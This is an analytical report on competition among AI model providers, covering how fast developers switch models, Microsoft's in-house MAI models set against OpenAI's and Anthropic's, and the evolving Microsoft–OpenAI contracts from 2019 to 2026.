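How much developers cared about model quality depended on the work. In programming, which made up half of the classified traffic, a frontier model's share halved in 9 weeks. Halving took 19 weeks in finance, 22 in legal work and 29 in role-play. In translation, the share didn't fall during the first year, but it may fall later, because developers were still adopting new models for translation through much of that time. The estimated effect of capability on model choice was also strongest in programming and weakest in trivia. These differences fit Satya Nadella's argument that a better model now adds little to many routine business tasks, but developers still switch to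 better models for programming, the largest market on OpenRouter.

The effect of capability weakened somewhat after May 2025, with its coefficient falling from 3.19 to 2.56. The researchers note that traffic was then concentrating on a few frontier models that differed little in capability. Buyers may have become slightly less sensitive to capability as the best models converged, but at 2.56 a model with a one-standard-deviation advantage still gets about 13 times the share.

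A model could lose market share without losing income, because the market was growing so fast. OpenRouter's paid revenue rose about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, and the median model still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than at the start. This may explain why *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) reached a calmer conclusion from earlier OpenRouter data. It found that new models gain users quickly and then level off within weeks. Some releases mainly brought in new users, others mainly took users from competitors, and many apps used several models at once. Fradkin inferred that models differ enough for labs to keep some pricing power.

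Zhu reports that Demirer and colleagues, who studied usage on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure in 2025, found that models of similar capability sold at widely different prices. In a commodity market, sellers of the expensive models would have had to match the lower prices or lose their customers. Buyers may have been paying for reliability or for features that benchmarks miss, or they may not have compared the alternatives.

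### Large companies move more slowly

OpenRouter leaves out most of the customers Microsoft cares about. Its users are developers who want to be able to switch models. It doesn't cover large companies with negotiated contracts or the labs' own consumer products. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to change models more slowly because they have tested and approved their existing systems.

The evidence on large companies is much weaker. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a market survey in which only 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a vendor they already used. It also reports that OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. The paper takes these numbers from elsewhere, so they are better treated as leads to check than as reliable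 measurements.

The two findings can both be true. Suppose companies spend $100 on models and OpenAI gets $50. If spending grows to $185 and all of the increase goes to other labs, OpenAI still gets $50, but its share falls from 50% to 27%. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* also interprets the numbers this way, with companies keeping OpenAI and buying the extra work from other labs.

A bank that has built its software on GPT through Azure will probably be slow to switch models, like other enterprise buyers, which protects OpenAI's place on Azure for a while. In Copilot, however, Microsoft chooses the model for most queries. If its own tests and contracts allow, it can switch to a better or cheaper model much as a developer on OpenRouter does. Its dependence on OpenAI's models may therefore weaken sooner in Copilot than on Azure.

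In the OpenRouter data, buyers used most of the fall in prices to move to better models. The price of a given level of quality fell 71% a year, but the average price buyers paid per token fell only 17% a year. Measured in logarithms, they took about 85% of the gain as better models and 15% as lower prices. Zhu's data help explain why, since each new model tends to enter at a price close to that of the models it surpasses. A lab that offered these buyers only last year's model would have lost nearly all of its share, while a lab with the newest model could still charge about as much as the previous leader had.

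## Microsoft's attempts to replace OpenAI's models in its own products

Microsoft can replace OpenAI's models most easily in Copilot. Since 2025 it has tried to do so by buying access to Anthropic's models and by training its own, called MAI, in its Microsoft AI division.

### What Microsoft built before October 2025

For most of the partnership, the contract limited Microsoft's freedom to train models that would compete with OpenAI's. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reports that the 2025 renegotiation removed that limit. Microsoft still released models before then, but several relied heavily on other companies' models. According to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, Microsoft made its Phi models by distilling GPT-4 and GPT-5, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. MAI-DS-R1 was a version of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1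 that Microsoft had trained further.

Microsoft set up its AI division on 19 March 2024 under DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*. The division released its first in-house large language model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* reports that Microsoft trained it on roughly 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while xAI had used more than 100,000 for its Grok model. Suleyman told Semafor that the model was "punching way above its weight". A few weeks later he told employees that 15,000 chips was "a tiny cluster in the grand scheme of things", according to Warren's *Microsoft ai training capacity investments in house models*. He wanted Microsoft to be able to build frontier models of all sizes and to keep using other companies' models where needed.

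Suleyman had presented the gap as partly deliberate. In April 2025 he told CNBC that it was cheaper to stay three to six months behind the leading labs. That strategy is sensible, but the contract left him little choice at the time, so it's hard to tell how much he preferred it.

### Claude in Copilot

Microsoft could bring in another lab's model much sooner than it could build one. In September 2025 it added Anthropic's Claude to Microsoft 365 Copilot, starting with Researcher, an agent for long research questions, and Copilot Studio, where companies build their own agents. In November it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure. Microsoft booked a $3.2 billion paper gain on the investment in the June 2026 quarter alone.

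Claude gave Microsoft a real alternative to GPT, but probably an expensive one. Microsoft's licence lets it run OpenAI's models on its own machines, so it pays mainly for computing when it uses GPT, but it also has to pay Anthropic when it uses Claude. *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) cites a Bloomberg source who said that by the summer of 2026 Microsoft was worried about the cost of both labs' best models. *Microsoft Just Unveiled a New Coding Model* (Frenette, 2026) reported in June that Microsoft was cancelling its internal licences for Claude Code and deploying its own coding model instead.

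### The models of June 2026

At its Build conference on 2 June, Microsoft announced seven MAI models. The most ambitious was MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. It has a mixture-of-experts design, so it uses only about 35 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters for each token, which keeps the computing power needed to run it low.

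IntuitionLabs' *Microsoft MAI models explained* lists the model's price as $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, costs $4 and $20, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol*.

MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Pro, the coding test PitchBook used to compare labs, behind Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Microsoft tested its own model but took the rivals' scores from their developers, so the conditions may have differed. Both rivals already had newer versions by then. In PitchBook's figures, Opus 4.8 led Microsoft's model by 16 points and GPT-5.5 led it by six. MAI-Thinking-1 did better on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, scoring 97.0% and beating Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-sized model.

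Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* reports that human raters from the company Surge also preferred the model to Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons. Raters in such tests reward a pleasant style as well as correct answers, as Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 when raters approved of models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Together, the results put Microsoft's first reasoning model roughly level with a rival's second-best model and a generation behind the best ones.

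Microsoft put more emphasis on the model's origins. In its technical report, Microsoft AI (2026) says it used no text generated by language models in pretraining, tried to remove such text from its collected data, and did not distill any other company's model. Bouchard, in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?*, points out that this claim is narrower than it sounds, because later stages of training used synthetic practice environments and self-distillation, where a model learns from its own or its predecessors' output. Still, this was a break from Phi. If Microsoft falls out with OpenAI, it can more safely keep using a model that contains nothing of GPT.

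### Replacing GPT on common tasks

A small June model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, mattered more to Microsoft's products. Microsoft trained it to work inside GitHub Copilot. In July, Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* compared it with two other small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using data from millions of developers. Developers accepted about 10% more of its code suggestions, and its median token usage was 10% lower. Microsoft then trained the model further in a simulated Excel environment, where it learned to use spreadsheet tools.

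Microsoft says the resulting model is on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common Excel tasks and costs less to run. It based the comparison on feedback from people using Excel. This is better evidence than a benchmark in that the tasks were real, but users may not notice a wrong formula. Microsoft did not publish the scores or how much money the model saves.

Microsoft also didn't say which GPT-5.6 it meant. OpenAI sells three, which *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) scores at 59 (Sol), 55 (Terra) and 51 (Luna) on a combined index. Luna costs about 80% less per task than Sol. Matching Sol with a small model would be impressive, but if Microsoft meant Luna, the result would mostly show that it had caught up with OpenAI's own cheap model.

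The claimed savings from Microsoft's Excel model are easier to believe than its claimed parity with OpenAI's models. Microsoft can run the model on Nvidia's H100 and A100 chips, which are several years old, and keep its newest machines for other work. In June, Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) reported that an earlier Excel model matched GPT-5.4 on public and private benchmarks and was up to ten times more efficient.

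Microsoft has cut costs further on tasks narrower than writing formulas. Nadella told investors in July that a small MAI voice model had cut graphics chip costs by 89% in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business software, and that an MAI image model had cut them by up to 84% in PowerPoint. He also said that MAI-Cyber-1-Flash outperformed Anthropic's much larger Mythos model on security work at half the cost. That result depended on combining MAI-Cyber-1-Flash with Microsoft's multi-agent security harness, so it compares a whole system with a model.

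Microsoft's MAI models were handling very little of Copilot's work when Bloomberg reported the switch on 7 July. Wheatley reports that Microsoft had moved "tens of thousands of prompts" in programs like Excel and Outlook to them, while Copilot processed many millions a week. Even if MAI models handled 90,000 of two million prompts a week, their share would be under 5%. Stan, drawing on the same report, writes that Microsoft switched in cases where its own models were cheaper or data-storage location rules favoured them, and that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most Copilot traffic.

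Microsoft's price advantage didn't last long either. CentrumXP's *Microsoft wypuścił ulepszony i tańszy model MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026), a Polish report, says cheap Chinese models and OpenAI's Luna soon overshadowed MAI-Code-1-Flash. In August Microsoft replaced it with a version that costs a quarter as much, and it retired the original on 10 September, about three months after launch. Microsoft has to keep making its small models cheaper for them to remain worth using, because OpenAI's are getting cheaper too.

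### What MAI-Base-2 was tested on

On 15 October Microsoft announced that it had finished pretraining MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active. Business Insider reported that Suleyman told a staff meeting the same day that the model was stronger than the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the computing power OpenAI had used.

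Suleyman was comparing two base models. A base model is the result of pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. It can continue a document, but it isn't yet an assistant. In post-training, the lab teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools.

凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese account of the Business Insider report, describes the test as a measure of how well a model understands and predicts patterns in information. Labs usually score prediction by giving the model text it hasn't seen and recording the probability *p* it gave to each token that came next. The average of −ln *p* over all the tokens is the log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one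 half would score 0.69.

Outsiders could not check the claim in October, but on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's log-perplexity figures and proposed that labs use the measure to set shared limits on AI development. Pachocki acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Suleyman replied the same day that Microsoft's model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, according to *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026). The table compares this score with those listed in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). Its last column converts each score into a typical probability, assuming natural logarithms.

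| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

The small gap between the last two rows compounds with each token. Over 100 tokens, the OpenAI model at 0.76 gives the correct text about 365 times the probability that MAI-Base-2 does. On this scale, Microsoft has covered about 60% of the distance from GPT-4 to that model.

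By November Suleyman had softened his wording, putting his model "in the same ballpark" as the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Both statements may be accurate. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that OpenAI's test uses the company's internal source code, and Microsoft's private tests may have used other kinds of text, so a model can be ahead on one and slightly behind on the other. The November claim is safer to rely on, since OpenAI had seen it and could have objected.

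Both statements are limited evidence about finished models, for two reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the perplexity of OpenAI's base models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the products improved enormously. Nearly all the progress came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Microsoft could therefore match OpenAI's base model and still have a clearly worse assistant. Mowshowitz also warns that scores from different labs are hard to compare, because each lab divides text into tokens in its own way. If one lab's tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict.

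The claim that MAI-Base-2 used a quarter of the computing of OpenAI's model, code-named Spud, is weaker than it sounds. According to *The Sol Also Rises*, OpenAI finished pretraining Spud in March. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 in August and September, so it could draw on about five more months of the field's improvements in training methods. OpenAI had also designed Spud partly to test how large a model it could serve from the very fast chips of its supplier Cerebras.

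And the rival was no longer OpenAI's best. GPT-6 Sol had superseded GPT-5.6 Sol by early September, before Suleyman spoke.

Microsoft disclosed more about efficiency than about quality. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* that training took 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. MAI-1-preview had used about as many chips, but much older ones. Microsoft also said its model was 4 to 12 times more efficient to pretrain than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which it considers the best open base model. Suleyman told staff the model was 12 times more efficient, the top of that range. In October the model was still in post-training, and Microsoft gave no release date, price or public benchmark results.

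### How independent the in-house effort is

Suleyman could make the comparison only because Microsoft has information about OpenAI that the public doesn't. GPT-5.6 customers get the finished model, so they can't measure the base model underneath, and they don't know how much computing OpenAI used to train it. According to 凤凰网, Suleyman told staff that Microsoft had made its comparisons "privately" and in confidence, using technical information it held about OpenAI's models. 新浪网's *微软AI首席执行官苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (2026) reports that Microsoft later published its score on OpenAI's test with OpenAI's permission.

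This access probably helped Microsoft train its own models. Training runs at this scale are expensive, and a team that knows how large a leading lab's model is and how well it predicts text can tell during its own run whether it is on course and avoid some failed experiments. Independent labs such as Mistral have to guess. The contract also gave Microsoft rights to some of OpenAI's research methods for a time. There is no public evidence that Microsoft used those methods in MAI-Base-2, but outsiders can't rule it out.

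Microsoft's effort to build its own models is therefore less independent as research than it looks, but it gives Microsoft nearly as much leverage in a negotiation as a fully independent effort would. If OpenAI cut Microsoft off, Microsoft would keep MAI-Base-2 and the people who trained it. It would lose its private view of OpenAI's future work, so its later models might fall further behind.

The size of Microsoft's lag matters because OpenAI's pretraining is improving quickly again. Mowshowitz describes a huge improvement in OpenAI's base models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the concern that this progress might be partly an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test uses only a small amount of text. But if the trend is real, Microsoft has matched a model that OpenAI has since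 greatly improved on.

### The seven models of November 2026

On 17 November Microsoft released seven more models, this time promoting them mainly on price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) and its product page, *MAI Code 2 and Flash*, compare three of them with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as follows. All the figures are Microsoft's own.

| Microsoft model | Task | Rival | Quality relative to rival | Price relative to rival |
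|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | Coding | GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | about 40% |
| MAI Code 2 | Coding | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 5% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Routine coding | GPT-6 Luna | equal | 65% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Routine coding | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 112% | 20% |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | Security (CyberGymE2E) | GPT-6 Astra | better | under 2%, per task |

The first row was out of date by 18 November, a day after the launch, when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were on sale through OpenRouter, according to overfeed.news. Microsoft had also compared its coding model with Sol rather than Astra, OpenAI's more capable model. MAI Code 2 therefore appears to have come close to OpenAI's second-tier model of the previous release.

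That would be good enough for many buyers. Suppose GPT-6.1 Sol completes 60% of a company's coding tasks at $1 per attempt. If the 98% carries over, MAI Code 2 completes 58.8% at 40 cents per attempt. On 1,000 tasks, the company saves $600 but gets 12 more failures, so switching saves money if each extra failure costs less than $50 to fix. An hour of a programmer's time usually costs more than that, so a company doing difficult work might well stay with Sol.

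The case for replacing Claude is much stronger. If both rows come from the same test, Opus 5.5 costs eight times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol at these prices and scores only about 2% higher. On the same 1,000 tasks, moving from Opus to MAI Code 2 would save $7,600 and cause about 24 more failures, so it would save money overall unless each extra failure cost more than about $310. These estimates assume that the models use similar numbers of tokens. A cheap model that takes twice as many attempts loses half of its price advantage.

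In-house models save Microsoft more when they replace Anthropic's models than when they replace OpenAI's, and the licence makes the difference larger. Ehsan writes that whenever Microsoft answers a query with its own model, it keeps the margin it would otherwise pay a partner. That describes Claude better than GPT, because Microsoft already runs GPT itself, and replacing it in Copilot mostly saves chips. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, was probably right to call the use of more varied models "a margin improvement opportunity", but much of that margin may come out of Anthropic's revenue.

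Microsoft's customer examples are impressive but selective. A developer of automated-driving software fine-tuned MAI Code 2 Flash on its own past corrections. In 44% of the cases where frontier models' fixes had needed human rework, the tuned model's fix was ready to use, at less than a tenth of the cost. The figure covers only those cases, so it doesn't show how often the tuned model failed where the frontier models had succeeded, which the company would need to know before dropping them. A telecoms company reports that its own version of the model beats GPT-6.1 Sol at standard 5G network analysis and is 50 times cheaper, but it uses the larger MAI Code 2 for more complex workflows.

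### The work that stays with OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft markets these models mainly for routine work. It sells MAI Code 2 for "everyday engineering tasks" and the Flash version for high-volume routine coding. In Excel, it claims parity only on the most common tasks. When Nadella praised MAI-Code-1-Flash in July, he added that developers on GitHub Copilot still had frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that harder programming goes to those models. Copilot Cowork, the agent for long office tasks, launched on Anthropic's models. Microsoft has not published a split of Copilot's traffic since the July report, and nothing it released in November would obviously have moved the difficult work to its own models.

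In June, Suleyman said there was no urgent need to close a gap of three or six months because Microsoft has OpenAI, Anthropic and thousands of other models, according to The Executive Brief's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft was “set free” from OpenAI six months ago*. He expressed the same patience in 2025, but it now depends on Microsoft having these suppliers. If one of the labs stopped selling its best models or raised its prices sharply, being six months behind would hurt Microsoft more.

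Microsoft's AI chief wants the company to be able to build leading models at frontier scale within five years, he said in the June interview reproduced in *Microsoft AI chief says company was “set free” from OpenAI* (2026). That would be by mid-2031, shortly before Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs out in 2032.

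## What the contracts have let each side do, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft's licence and its end date come from a series of contracts that also set what each company could withhold from the other. Before the first contract, OpenAI could change suppliers. Exhibits from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, reviewed by GeekWire, show that OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud until 2016, then moved to Microsoft's. A year later it took a project to beat the best players of the video game Dota 2 to Google, because Microsoft's executives thought it would cost them too much. In early 2018 Kevin Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

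Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier in July 2019, and the two companies have rewritten the terms at least five times since. Much of what outsiders know about the versions up to early 2025 comes from *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), published by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA had access to the companies' contracts and internal documents, but it blacked out many details before publishing.

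The right of first refusal in the table let Microsoft match a rival's offer to supply OpenAI before OpenAI could accept it. The AGI clause set out how Microsoft's rights would change if OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence.

| Version | Cloud supply | Microsoft's licence | Selling and revenue share | AGI clause | Microsoft's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019, revised March 2021 | Microsoft only | Commercial licence, exclusive for GPT-3 from 2020 | Microsoft does the selling at first; from 2021 OpenAI may sell too | AGI falls outside the licence | $1 billion, then up to $2 billion more; returns capped |
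| January 2023 | Microsoft only | Exclusive; agreement runs to 2030 | Each pays the other a share | AGI falls outside the licence | $10 billion more; returns capped |
| January 2025 | Right of first refusal on new capacity; API stays on Azure | No announced change | No announced change | No announced change | No announced change |
| October 2025 | Any supplier; API stays on Azure | Models and products to 2032; exclusive until AGI | Continues until AGI | A panel must verify AGI; Microsoft keeps its licence afterwards | About 27%, returns no longer capped |
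| April 2026 | Any supplier; any cloud may sell; new products reach Azure first | To 2032, not exclusive | Only OpenAI pays, to 2030, up to a cap | No effect on payments | Remains a major shareholder |

### Exclusive supply and an investor's veto

Microsoft's first $1 billion bought it an effective veto over certain OpenAI decisions, as well as a licence and a customer. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists these "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, mergers and payouts to partners. They needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution, and Microsoft accounted for 85% of the total. The veto seems to have drawn little attention in 2019, but it turned out to be one of the most valuable things Microsoft bought.

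The 2019 terms made Microsoft solely responsible for commercialising the partnership's technology, and the 2021 revision allowed OpenAI to sell some of it as well. The rule must have been looser in practice, since OpenAI was already selling model access to developers in 2020. In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3. According to the CMA's description of the 2023 contract, "exclusive" there means that OpenAI keeps the same rights but can't grant them to anyone else. If the GPT-3 licence worked the same way, Google and Amazon could not have bought one.

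Microsoft could also withhold the next investment. Mira Murati, who then ran partnerships at OpenAI, testified that Altman called a 2022 revenue target of $100 million important for keeping Microsoft's money coming. She wrote in her notes at the time that Nadella and Scott needed to see the target met to justify a further investment of as much as $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales team. Microsoft had no contractual right to set OpenAI's strategy, but it helped steer the company towards the product business OpenAI had hoped to avoid.

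OpenAI could withhold much less in these years. It chose which models to build and controlled the definition of AGI, but it had one supplier and one dominant investor. Still, in April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest again, Nadella wrote in an email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire's account of his testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. Joel Spolsky had used the same history of IBM and Microsoft to explain complements.

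### The 2023 expansion bound both companies

The January 2023 contract, signed with a $10 billion investment, gave Microsoft the most power it has had over OpenAI's business. OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure and buy dedicated supercomputers that Microsoft would build. It also needed Microsoft's consent for some of its commercial plans, though the CMA blacked out most of the details.

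The shortage of computing shows how much exclusive supply could matter. Around the end of January 2023, Altman texted Nadella that ChatGPT had reached its capacity limit of 6 million daily users and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Because Microsoft was its exclusive supplier, OpenAI could not go to Google or Amazon for more machines. Microsoft presumably wanted ChatGPT to grow and was short of chips itself, so this doesn't show that it held back supply on purpose.

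The exclusive contract weakened Microsoft's outside option as well as OpenAI's. Nadella testified that the investment was a "one-way door" because Microsoft couldn't build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself, and had to divert scarce machines from its own AI teams. He said he insisted on access to the intellectual property because Microsoft was outsourcing much of its core technical development and taking "a massive dependency on OpenAI". Microsoft's own models lagged for years afterwards, partly because of this choice.

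### Why the AGI clause was a threat

In 2019 OpenAI offered Microsoft only its "pre-AGI" technologies, which implied that Microsoft would not get AGI itself. It was never clear how anyone would know when OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is a reasonable description of a goal but a poor contractual test.

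Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost under the AGI clause. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void. GeekWire reports that Microsoft would have lost access only to future models. The CMA also describes a narrower loss, in which AGI was an exception to the licence and OpenAI kept exclusive rights to that technology alone. The CMA could read the contract, so its version is probably more accurate.

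The narrower version would still have hurt Microsoft, since buyers in the OpenRouter data quickly abandon old models. If Microsoft had kept GPT-4 but lost every later model, Copilot would soon have been running on an obsolete one.

OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Nolan reports that Microsoft feared it might declare this prematurely because of an impressive new model. If Microsoft thought there was even a modest chance of losing access to the next generation of models, it had a reason to make concessions in other negotiations, whether or not OpenAI ever made the declaration.

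But the threat of an AGI declaration may have been weaker than Microsoft's worry suggests. Willison relays The Information's report that, under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Microsoft was by far the largest of those investors. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. If both figures are right, OpenAI could not properly have declared AGI until its systems could earn enough to pay Microsoft in full.

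That left two weaknesses. The test concerned what OpenAI's systems were able to earn, not what they had earned, so OpenAI could have made the declaration based on a forecast. Microsoft could have challenged the forecast only after the declaration, presumably in court, while its customers waited to find out which models they could use.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the OpenAI nonprofit fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board. The 2019 and 2021 contracts had given Microsoft the right to appoint a director, but it never did, and the 2023 contract dropped that right. Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.

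By Saturday evening Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had a new subsidiary ready to register on Monday morning. Nadella later confirmed Microsoft's estimate that it would cost about $25 billion to hire OpenAI's team and match the pay and unvested shares they would leave behind. On Sunday night he announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman. On Monday a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. On Tuesday morning Scott publicly promised a job to anyone who came. That night OpenAI announced Altman's return and a mostly new board.

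The staff's threat was credible because Microsoft had what they needed to keep working: money, the machines on which they trained their models, and a licence to the models. Musk's lawyers later emphasized Nadella's boast that year that "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data", as reported in Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the board and made the staff's threats much more believable, according to California Insider.

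After reviewing the internal documents, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced these events but had not driven them. It thought Altman might not have got his job back without Microsoft's support. But OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the petition, and Microsoft had little direct contact with the directors.

Microsoft's influence over the choice of new directors was similarly mixed. Altman ran names past Nadella, Scott and Smith by text message. GeekWire reports from the unredacted messages that Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who used to run Google Cloud, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Neither joined the board. But when Smith called Larry Summers "too risky", Altman said he would accept Summers anyway, and Summers was appointed. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored all his suggestions.

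This gave Microsoft strong leverage, but only because it and OpenAI's staff wanted the same thing. In a later dispute over cloud exclusivity or revenue, Altman and his employees would oppose Microsoft, which could not threaten to hire away people who were happy where they were. Carrying out the offer would also have had significant drawbacks for Microsoft. Nadella said in his deposition that it was "definitely not my preferred thing" and that the worst outcome would have been OpenAI's people leaving for competitors.

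Microsoft gained little lasting control from the crisis over Sam Altman's firing. Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* that Nadella wanted changes in how the nonprofit was run, since "surprises are bad". In December 2023 Microsoft got the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings, but it gave up that right seven months later.

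### The January 2025 change and the British inquiry

In January 2025, after OpenAI's demand for computing had grown quickly, the companies agreed to replace Microsoft's exclusive right to supply new capacity with a right of first refusal. If Microsoft could not supply everything OpenAI wanted, OpenAI could buy the rest elsewhere. Microsoft also let OpenAI build additional capacity with others, mainly for research and training. That permission made possible Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres.

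OpenAI gained more from this revision. For the first time since 2019, it could use other suppliers for training, so one slow supplier could no longer hold up its next model. OpenAI's API still had to run on Azure, which was the term that mattered most to Microsoft's own sales. Microsoft also received a large new purchase commitment and no longer took the blame for every shortage.

Six weeks later, the CMA closed its inquiry into the partnership. The inquiry had begun in December 2023, after Altman's return, to find out whether Microsoft had in effect taken control of OpenAI. British merger law distinguishes between material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy, and de facto control, the ability to determine it. An investor that moves from the first to the second may trigger a merger review, even if it buys no shares.

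The CMA found that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but not control. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019, but too much time had passed for the CMA to review the 2019 change. The CMA found no later change of control, so it had no power to review the deal. It stressed that this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. Nadella testified at the Musk trial that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control over the company, according to The Wall Street Journal as cited by Redmondmag (2026).

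The CMA's decision contains some of the best evidence on how Microsoft used its position. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a plan to work with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The CMA also found that Microsoft's control over computing had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies on other clouds. But Microsoft seems to have been content with OpenAI's deal with Apple, and in August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which competed directly for Microsoft's business customers.

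At the start of the CMA's inquiry, OpenAI said that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it. By September 2024 it was describing Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs to its business, with examples of how Microsoft had used it. OpenAI was probably seeking looser terms by then, which gave it a reason to emphasise its dependence, but the CMA found support for the later account in both companies' internal documents.

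The CMA's inquiry may have strengthened OpenAI's bargaining position. *Open and shut?*, an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, notes that the companies changed material terms during the investigation, possibly in response to it. The CMA relied partly on the January changes in deciding that Microsoft lacked control. If Microsoft had insisted on keeping full exclusivity, it would have risked a longer investigation.

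### How Microsoft used its veto in 2025

Microsoft's 2019 veto became important when OpenAI decided to turn its capped-profit company into one that could issue ordinary shares. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on investments and acquisitions, testified that the approval rights covered this kind of change. OpenAI needed to finish by the end of 2025 because a funding round led by SoftBank depended on it. Microsoft could refuse or delay its approval.

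OpenAI had anticipated this in October 2024, when it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use its position over the restructuring to increase its influence. The CMA classed the right as an ordinary investor protection but said Microsoft's possible use of it was consistent with a high degree of influence.

The two sides also argued over what OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, put it at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, put it at $353 billion. Microsoft was probably converting a claim to limited profits into shares, so a lower valuation would give it a larger stake. A claim worth $100 billion, for example, would convert into 28% of a company worth $353 billion and 56% of one worth $177 billion. The companies settled on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, which later funding diluted to about 27%.

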